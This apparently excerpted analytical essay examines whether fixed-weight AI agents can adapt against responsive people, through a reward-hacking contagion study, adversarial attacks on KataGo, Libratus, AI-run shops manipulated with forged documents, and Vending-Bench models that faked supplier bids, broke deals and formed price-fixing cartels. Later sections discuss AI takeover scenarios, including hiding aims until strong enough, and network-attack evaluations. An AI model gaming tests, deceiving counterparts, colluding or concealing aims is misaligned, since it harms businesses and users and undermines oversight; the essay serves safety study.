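Agents can also learn from others still at work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. All the models had fixed weights. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Its instructions were not to write code specially to satisfy the tests, and to report a task it could not complete.

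When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some agents had cheated before there was anything to copy, mostly because of one sentence telling them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

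Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them went on to cheat. Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

So a habit can spread through a population in a few rounds without retraining. It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent received only written notes from the first one, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. The results also depend on the model. Most of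 the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the agents already knew how to cheat. They mainly learned that cheating worked and that the system allowed it. Learning this is much easier than discovering a way around an obstacle that no copy has overcome. But the experiments do show how quickly a discovery might spread once one agent has made it.

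Suppose fifty copies try fifty similar targets one after another, and each copy has a 2% chance of finding a weakness that all the targets share. If they work separately, one success is the average result. Now suppose that the first successful copy posts its method and half of the later copies manage to use it. With N tries, a chance p of discovery and a chance q of copying it successfully, the expected number of successes is

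S + q(N − S/p), where S = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

S is the chance that anyone finds the weakness, and S/p is the average number of tries used looking for it. With N = 50, p = 2% and q = 50%, the result is 0.64 + 0.5 × (50 − 31.8) = 9.7 successes instead of one. Most of that advantage disappears if the targets differ, or if the first success prompts the other defenders to fix the weakness.

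## Go and poker programs against opponents who look for a weakness

When attackers find a weakness, defenders may repair it, and the attackers may then look for another. Go and poker programs provide unusually good records of such contests, because the rules never change and researchers can count every win. Bouchard tells an anecdote about StarCraft players who worked out how to beat AlphaStar, and researchers have measured much the same thing in Go. KataGo, which plays Go, and Libratus, which plays poker, are not language models and could not read an account of their own defeats, so their history shows what a responsive opponent can do to a program that learns nothing from its context.

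### The ring attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a search to try out possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, each roughly one position examined.

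In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary started with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it moved from old, weak versions to stronger ones that searched more. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost every game. But when they repeated the training against the repaired program, they got a new adversary with a different attack:

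1. The adversary builds a small group that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually places its own stones around the outside of the ring, often over more than a hundred moves.
4. It fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures the whole ring at once.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. In one game, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones at any time before move 189, and a person who had played for a few months might have found the right move.

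The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at that setting is much stronger than the best human players. Yet the adversary was bad at Go. It lost to a novice on the research team and earned a beginner's ranking over more than 2,300 games on a public server.

People could learn the attack too. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* reports that Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, was one level below the top amateur rank. He studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help during play, won 14 of 15 against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on the server. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* adds that he distracted the program elsewhere on the board while he surrounded its stones. He also won after giving it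 nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost always be enough for a human professional to win. Mezha.Media quotes him as saying that the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

### Why more search did not repair it

More search made the attack less reliable. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 when it used ten million. But ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a move that would save the game in five lost positions, and it chose a losing move in all five.

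Search fixes this mistake only if it reaches the capture. If it stops earlier, KataGo relies on its network's estimate, which wrongly rates the ring as safe. The number of possible continuations multiplies with each move. With five reasonable choices at every turn, a trap that closes in four moves has 5⁴ = 625 lines of play to check, while one that closes in nine has 5⁹, or about two million.

The adversary's training exploited this. Against KataGo with relatively little search, an early version of the adversary captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape. Against KataGo using ten million visits, the final version captured it after an average of 8.4 moves. With five choices per turn, two extra moves produce 25 times as many lines of play.

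KataGo also could not detect that it was losing the same way again. Its weights were fixed and its input described only the current game, so an opponent could win the fifteenth game as easily as the first. A human beginner who had lost a ring of stones could avoid losing the next one after a short explanation, and a language model could keep that explanation in its context.

### Retraining and three defences

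David Wu, KataGo's developer, began to repair the weakness in mid-December 2022. He hand-picked positions in which the ring attack was under way, and about 0.08% of KataGo's practice games then started from them. When KataGo used search with a network released in May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 games against it.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 17.5% with 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way. The further training took 1,155 GPU days (one GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day), on top of the 2,223 for the original attack. Adapting to the repaired networks made the adversary worse against the old KataGo, where its win rate fell from 97% to 56%.

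Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was Wu's method, which by then had been running for much longer. For the second, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

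| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
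| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of its own research. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. In February 2024 Wu added examples of this attack and of the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. Even so, the researchers trained a ring attacker that won more than half its games against the May network.

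The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. One new attacker won 81% of games against the version that had gone through nine rounds, but only 4% when that version searched eight times as much. More search also makes the attack harder for people, because they have to play more precisely. *Adversarial policies in Go* records a game in which Pelrine still beat the December 2023 network by hand, but KataGo was using only one visit per move.

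Tseng and colleagues found that a network could learn to stop a known attack with little computing. Over their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. But each repair was too narrow. Rings differ in size, position and contents, and a network that had learned to handle some still misjudged others. These differences hardly matter to people. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training method is the cause. A program that practises only against itself rarely sees rings, so it learns little about them.

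They also suggest a defence that updates the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. In 2026, Fallah and colleagues tried something similar with a language model that had to keep to its rules under pressure, and it worked fairly well.

The ring attack may still work on current programs. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智”* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, a Chinese player with eight world titles, said in a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. That sounds like the ring attack, but he wasn't reporting a test.

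Also in 2026, the South Korean player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by adapting between games. He started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours to think while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he lost the first game badly. In the second he gave up his riskier approach and chose an opening that settled much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He won that game by four and a half points and then won the series, as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports. KataGo's weights were fixed, so it could not learn from one game to the next.

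### Libratus and its overnight repairs

Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, could make changes between days of play. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the game. In this version of poker, two players each hold two private cards, shared cards appear over four rounds of betting, and a player may bet any amount up to everything they have.

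A good poker strategy has to be partly random, because a player who always or never bluffs is easy to read. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, a program that tried to approximate a balanced strategy, which leaves an opponent nothing to exploit. The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve completely, so Libratus worked on three timescales.

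**Before the match**, it computed a complete strategy for a simplified game, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint. The simplified game allowed only certain bet sizes and, in the last two rounds, treated similar hands as identical. For example, it sorted 2.4 billion possible hands in the last round into 1.25 million groups. Libratus then played against itself and kept a running total for each action, called regret, of how much better that action would have been than its usual play. After each practice hand, the regret R(a) of an action a changes by

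v(a) − Σ p(b)v(b),

where v(a) is what the action would have earned, and the sum is the average over all available actions b, weighted by how likely Libratus was to choose them. Suppose folding earns 0, calling earns 10 and raising earns 50, and all three are equally likely. The average is 20, so the regrets change by −20, −10 and +30, and Libratus will raise more often in future. Its opponent in practice adjusts in the same way, so raising may not stay the best choice. The average strategy over all the practice hands gradually approaches a balanced one.

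During a hand, usually from the third betting round on, Libratus worked out a new, more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand, without grouping similar cards together. If an opponent bet $150 and the simplified game contained only bets of $100 and $200, it calculated a response to $150 instead of rounding. The new strategy could fit badly with the rest of the blueprint and give the opponent a weakness to exploit. To prevent this, Libratus calculated it against an imagined opponent who could, with each possible hand, either play on against the new strategy or take what that hand would have earned under the blueprint. A new strategy that made things easier for the opponent would therefore score badly.

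**Overnight**, Libratus repaired its blueprint. In the first two rounds it normally followed the blueprint and rounded unusual bets to the nearest size in it, which left small errors for the professionals to exploit. After each day's play, it looked for first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any in the blueprint. It computed responses to some of these and added the ones that were ready by morning. It did not try to model individual players' habits. Brown and Sandholm explain that a program that tries to exploit an opponent's mistakes usually becomes exploitable too.

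Libratus finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. It won an average of $14.72 per hand, or about 15% of the big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets. It beat all four professionals individually.

Calculating during each hand improved Libratus's results against Baby Tartanian8, an earlier champion program. Using only its blueprint, Libratus lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, a margin too small to distinguish from a draw. With the full in-hand calculation, it won by 63 thousandths. In a much smaller version of poker, calculating a response to an unfamiliar bet, instead of rounding the bet to a familiar size, reduced the program's losses against the opponent best able to exploit it by more than 90%.

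Brown and Sandholm say that the overnight repairs gradually narrowed the gaps in Libratus's strategy, but they don't give a separate figure for the repairs' effect. The calculation during each hand may have been enough to win the match. It was also a limited form of adaptation within the task. Libratus could respond to a new bet during the hand because it already had the complete rules of the game and could calculate the consequences.

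### Why the poker repairs lasted

In the timescale model, the retraining delay for a gap in Libratus's strategy was about a day, and without retraining the gap could have stayed useful to the professionals for most of the 20 days. KataGo's repair took months, and it was also less general. Libratus computed a response to each added bet size that worked against any player who used that size, while KataGo mostly learned about rings like the ones it trained on. Retraining every night might have closed each known ring attack sooner, but the next ring could still have been different enough to work.

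The attackers also had very different opportunities to practise. The professionals had no copy of Libratus to practise against, so their experiments lost them chips and used up hands in the match. The Go researchers had a frozen copy of KataGo, and their program played more than a million games against it before finding a reliable attack. With a copy of Libratus and a million practice hands, the professionals might have found more gaps than it could repair in a night.

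The Go adversary also had fixed weights during testing, so neither player learned anything during a game. The sceptic's premise that fixed-weight models learn little within a task was true of both, yet the adversary still won 97% of the time because it had learned beforehand against a target that stayed the same. An attacker with a copy of its target may be able to practise beforehand instead of learning during the task.

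The adversary's preparation against one opponent was expensive and worked poorly against others. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against another strong Go program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. Pelrine, who understood the idea behind the attack, could adjust it to a new opponent and beat Leela Zero by hand.

### Language models against players who adapt

Language models can use the record of a game during play, so in principle they can do some of what Pelrine and Shin did. Researchers have mostly tested this in simple repeated games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player always scores more in a round by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that models detected a change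 in their opponent's strategy within a few rounds and adjusted their play, but concluded that they are worse than humans at adapting to changes in the interaction.

Adapting within a few rounds is less impressive in this game than it would be in Go or poker, because each player has only two choices and can see what the opponent chose. If an opponent who has cooperated 90% of the time defects three times in a row, that suggests a new strategy, because the old one would produce three straight defections with a probability of only 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Three raises in a row in poker are weaker evidence of a new strategy, because the player may simply have good cards.

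Negotiation is closer to the situations that worry people. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) had a language model negotiate repeatedly with the same opponent. A model with the earlier negotiations in its context simulated the opponent to predict what the real one would do next. The paper rejects training a model to imitate the opponent after every negotiation, because this would be too slow and need too much data for adaptation during play. The simulated opponent serves the same purpose as KataGo's network did in the Go adversary's search, but the Go adversary could query the real network, while the negotiator has to guess from a few past conversations.

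Training can prepare a model to influence a responsive opponent as well as predict one. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained agents to steer other players' behaviour to the agents' advantage in three simple repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers lengthened the games to 50 and 100 rounds, the agents exploited their opponents about as well as before. Here too, slow training produced a skill that is useful within a task, though the players had only two moves to choose from.

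Some poker researchers have gone back to exploiting weak players, which Libratus mostly avoided. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained an agent against strong versions of itself, older versions that might have flaws, and simple hand-written players with common human faults, such as betting too aggressively or too cautiously. The strong opponents were meant to keep the agent's basic strategy sound while it learned to punish mistakes.

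*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) gives an example of the risk that Brown and Sandholm described. It tested three families of language models in small card and dice games over 2,000 hands, alongside a simple program that modeled its opponent and played the best response to that model. The simple program adapted early against an opponent with obvious faults, but in one small poker game against a nearly balanced opponent, its results got worse over time. Its model did not account for the opponent's hidden card, so the best response to that model was itself easy to exploit.

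The same experiment shows how easily a test can miss learning. Its main measure compared the first thousand hands with the second thousand, and in most cases the simple program's results hardly changed. Against the weak opponent, this was because the program had finished adapting within the first thousand hands. A language model with equally steady results might have learned its opponent's habits in the first hundred hands, or not at all.

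## Running a business for weeks among people who respond

Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, have had language models run small businesses. Unlike an opponent in Go or poker, who can only make moves that the rules allow, a customer can flatter the shopkeeper, forge a document or gang up with others, and can come back the next week with a better idea. Most of the customers only wanted cheap snacks, but these experiments are probably the closest recorded case of an AI acting on its own for weeks while people push back.

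### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month in early 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office that consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked on Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic staff. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler, but Claudius was not told this. The shop's full history would not fit in the model's context, so the harness included tools for keeping notes.

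Claudius did respond to people. It quickly found suppliers for a Dutch chocolate milk that someone wanted. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and after others made similar requests, Claudius began to sell what it called "specialty metal items". It started taking pre-orders at a customer's suggestion. It also refused orders for sensitive items.

But the shop lost money. When someone offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It bought many metal cubes and priced them below cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Staff talked it into issuing discount codes, and it gave away goods from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

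Claudius could recognise a mistake and still repeat it. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. It may have forgotten the decision, or remembered it and given in to the next person who asked. Anthropic lists memory among the main difficulties and suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too quick to agree. Better notes would fix the forgetting, but the model may need retraining to stop it giving in so easily.

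Some of the trouble did not come from customers. On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after noticing that the date was April Fool's Day, and Anthropic could not explain what had triggered the episode.

### Better models, tools and procedures

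A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the following months. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model, though Anthropic had trained neither to run a shop. Claudius got software for tracking customers and orders, a display of what each item had cost, a browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Its prices rose and its promised delivery times got longer, but the business largely stopped having weeks with a loss, and it opened branches in New York and London.

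Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes and compares them to the procedures that help a firm's employees avoid repeating old mistakes. People had noticed what went wrong and written the remedy into the instructions. The shop adapted without retraining for the purpose, but its human supervisors did much of the adapting.

Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic installed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash refused just over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Some nights the two agents wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence". Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

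It is hard to tell which change made the shop profitable, because the weights, tools, instructions and colleagues all changed during the same few months. Anthropic's staff had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, which would affect the shop's accounts in much the same way as the shopkeeper learning to refuse such requests.

Those who kept trying still got results. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. During a vote on the chief executive's name, someone persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Someone then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir", after an employee, and Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive. The organisers had to take the post back from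 him.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

In November 2025 Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal try both versions of Claudius. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine, described the test in an article that To Vima republished. The first version, which again used Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a few people were talking to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the conversation. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a giveaway that was meant to last a day. Her colleague Rob Barry then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging for goods, so it cut every price to zero. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

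After a week, Anthropic brought in Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. The new agents ended the giveaway and for a while rejected requests for lower prices. Long came back with a forged document saying that the company existed partly to bring joy to the newsroom, and with minutes of an imaginary board meeting that suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash, who accepted the news after the two discussed it, and everything was free again.

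KataGo's repairs failed in a similar way, because attackers found a new version of the ring attack after each one. In the business case, the opponent needed a few days and no computing. The defenders also moved quickly, because Sonnet 4.5 already existed and swapping models takes very little time. The retraining delay only applies when no existing model can deal with the obstacle.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agents may have failed because their context filled up, which makes it easier for a model to lose track of its goals and rules. If so, a long campaign gives an advantage to the people an agent deals with, since every message they send fills more of its context. Two things limit how far the result generalises. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones customers use. Also, a shopkeeper has to talk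 to everyone who writes to it, while a fraudster or a spy can drop difficult contacts.

### A simulated year

Andon Labs also runs a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench, which fits thousands of decisions into a much shorter time. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* summarises the second version, in which each model runs the machine for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000. In a related test, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines and can email one another.

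Newer models do not always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It paid suppliers about twice the prices Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left its vending machine mostly empty. In the Arena, where customers nearly always buy the cheapest drink, it kept its Coke at the same high price after the Coke had stopped selling.

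Its notes were also disorganized. In a typical run it rewrote one strategy document about a hundred times and created a dozen overlapping files, some with names that differed only in capitalization. At the maximum setting it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so its context filled up sooner and the harness condensed it more than twice as often. With less reasoning it earned more, though still less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that it remembered things for longer because the harness condensed its context less often. In a task this long, extra reasoning can make the model lose what it learned earlier.

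Opus 4.8 was also more honest than the models before it. A post on X, reproduced by Backlist, attributes its lower score to weakness against hostile agents, citing Anthropic's published report on the model. Later Claude models went back to rougher methods. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 invented a cheaper rival quote to pressure a supplier and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In other Andon Labs simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

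In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated year of competition against GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with an average of $11,182, a record according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It made up supplier bids, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. All three models began to coordinate prices after learning that their vending machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. But a model could also win without deceit. In an earlier round GPT-5.5 came first by charging less, and its conduct was "basically clean", according to Sources.

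These models faced opponents that respond, and Opus 5 beat them. But its opponents were other AI models, and nobody in a simulation takes legal action. Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation, and sometimes considered what penalties the designers had programmed. The $63,000 estimate is for the version without competing machines, so the ratio of the two figures would not fairly measure how far Opus 5 was from a skilled human.

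### Learning during the year or before it

A final balance does not show when a model learned what it knew. An average of $11,182 could come from earning about $31 every day, or $20 a day in the first half of the year and about $41 in the second. The second pattern would be weak evidence of learning, because earnings can also rise when a business has more cash to buy stock. A better test would follow Asawa and colleagues, who compared agents that kept their experience with agents starting fresh. Halfway through the year, testers would give a new copy of the model, without notes, an identical machine with the same stock and cash, and measure how much less it earned than the original.

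The differences between versions are clearer. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 faced the same kinds of suppliers, and Opus 4.7 was much harder to cheat from the start. That difference was in the weights before the simulated year began. Developers could probably widen it by training models in thousands of copies of a simulated shop, which are easy to make. In 2025 Anthropic suggested rewarding good business decisions in training, which would use slow learning between versions to improve conduct over a long task.

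Real shops give some direct evidence about learning within a run, most of it unflattering to the AI agents. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with sales of over $14,000 (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). By June 2026 it had moved on to shops and cafés whose AI managers hired people (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). One of them is Andon Market in San Francisco, where a Claude-based agent called Luna started in spring 2026 with $100,000.

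Five months later the shop had $60,000 left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) collects reports from two publications whose journalists went there. When checking photographs of the shop floor, Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. The cover doesn't move and no opponent is involved, so one line in Luna's notes should have been enough to prevent the repeated mistake. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna also forgot a staff policy it had written, and someone had to remind it before it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

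The losses themselves are weaker evidence. Luna sells board games, soap dispensers and random paperbacks, and the clerk said it was almost as if he were running the shop. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. But new cafés with human managers lose money too, and neither business has a similar human-run one to compare it with.

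### What a time horizon measures

A common way to express how much a model can do alone is its time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in the time that a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on them, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. A simple curve of this kind is

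p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. With h = 27 hours and b = 1, the model completes 90% of three-hour tasks, half of 27-hour tasks and a quarter of 81-hour tasks. (The value of b is only for illustration.)

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). Three months of full-time human work is roughly 500 hours, which is 4.2 doublings from 27 hours, or about 15 months away if the trend continues.

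The hours measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the model works or can run, so they don't show that an AI could spend three months outwitting people. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which ran the first shop for a month, had a one-hour horizon. Few of its decisions would have taken a person an hour, and it failed at several that would have taken a minute, such as whether to accept $100 for a $15 purchase.

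METR's tasks are also largely software work, in which the problem stays the same while the model works on it, so the model's progress usually lasts. In a task where someone is resisting, that person can undo the progress. The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, which is fine for someone who can run the program again but not for an intruder whose first failure alerts the guards. A long horizon is still relevant to danger, because an agent that has one is better at planning and carrying out each step, but it doesn't show what happens when the other side responds.

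### Months of human countermeasures

The sceptic has a different argument for tasks that take months. The sceptic argues that an AI that wanted lasting power over people could not get it in one quick move, and would have to keep going while governments, companies and the public looked for ways to stop it. These opponents would learn from each encounter, and a model with fixed weights and an overfull context would fall behind.

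Few people have made this exact argument. Bouchard makes the same kind of argument in claiming that humans would beat AlphaStar over a hundred matches in a month, though not over five in a sitting. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They argue that the world is too chaotic for superior long-term planning to give an AI much of an advantage, and that people can use AI tools with short-term goals to counter a system with long-term ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, add that a system would have to prove reliable in less important jobs before anyone gave it power over important ones.

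A toy calculation shows why duration matters. Suppose that in each week people have a chance c of finding a countermeasure that ends the attempt. The chance that it survives n weeks is

(1 − c)ⁿ.

With c = 5%, it has a 90% chance of lasting two weeks, 26% of lasting half a year and 7% of lasting a year. If people learn as they go, c rises, which lowers the later figures, but c falls if the AI learns faster than they do.

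Holden Karnofsky (2022) gives the best-known reply in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagines AI systems about as capable as people, and estimates that the computing power needed to train the first of them could run several hundred million copies for about a year. These copies could earn money, recruit human allies and set up computers out of their opponents' reach. On this view, it hardly matters that a single run forgets things, because people would face a whole population of AIs with records, specialists and helpers.

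The shop experiments are relevant to each part of that reply, and so far they favour the sceptic. Claudius and Seymour Cash shared the same blind spots, and Seymour Cash approved most of what it was meant to prevent. Luna forgot its own policy despite having notes. Human helpers saved Claudius from an illegal contract, but it could not tell them apart from the people who were making things up. However, this evidence is about particular models from 2025 and 2026, while Karnofsky's argument is about systems that can do most of what people can. The AI shopkeepers were also trying to please their customers, which an AI seeking power would have no reason to do.

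The premise that retraining is slower than the task is false for an attempt that lasts a year, because the retraining delay is only 9 to 27 weeks. A criminal group running a long fraud would benefit, since it could switch to each new model as it came out. An AI working against its own developer could not rely on new versions, because the developer decides what goes into them and, once it knew of the attempt, would respond by training the next one not to continue it.

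Another reply is that most of the period may pass without any countermeasures. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI that hides its aims while it prepares and acts openly only when it is strong enough to win. People can't respond to what they haven't noticed, so only the weeks after discovery count in the toy calculation. If the open part takes two weeks, the AI has a 90% chance of getting through it, however long the preparation took. But the preparation would have to stay hidden across thousands of actions and perhaps many copies of the AI, and one careless message could alert people early.

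The shops cannot settle this disagreement, because their managers had no secret to keep and no single decisive act to carry out, and people could correct or replace them at any time. But the shops are evidence against the idea that people will withhold responsibility from AI agents after repeated failures. Claudius went bankrupt in a newsroom in 2025, and a few months later Andon Labs gave its next agent a credit card and a shop on a three-year lease. This was an experiment, but a company that expects the next model to be better might do the same in earnest.

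## Breaking into computer networks

The sceptic's first example of a task for which retraining comes too late was an agent trying to break into a guarded network. An attacker must take many steps to get in, obtain the passwords or permissions to move from one computer to the next, and finally control the machines that hold what it wants. Every network is a little different, and the people who run it may notice the intruder and respond.

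How hard it is to break into a network depends a lot on how freely the attacker can choose a target. A spy who wants one company's plans has to get past that company's defences, while a criminal who wants a ransom can try thousands of organisations and skip any that prove difficult. Most tests of AI agents give them a specific target, like the spy's, but the attacks that British authorities reported in autumn 2026 look more like the criminal's.

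### Networks with nobody on guard

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. In one of them, "The Last Ones", the attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over. Another, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in the attack scenario The Last Ones rose between versions, from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps at that budget, according to AISI's *Our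 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The larger budget helped without any retraining, though some of the gain may come from more attempts rather than from learning within the task.

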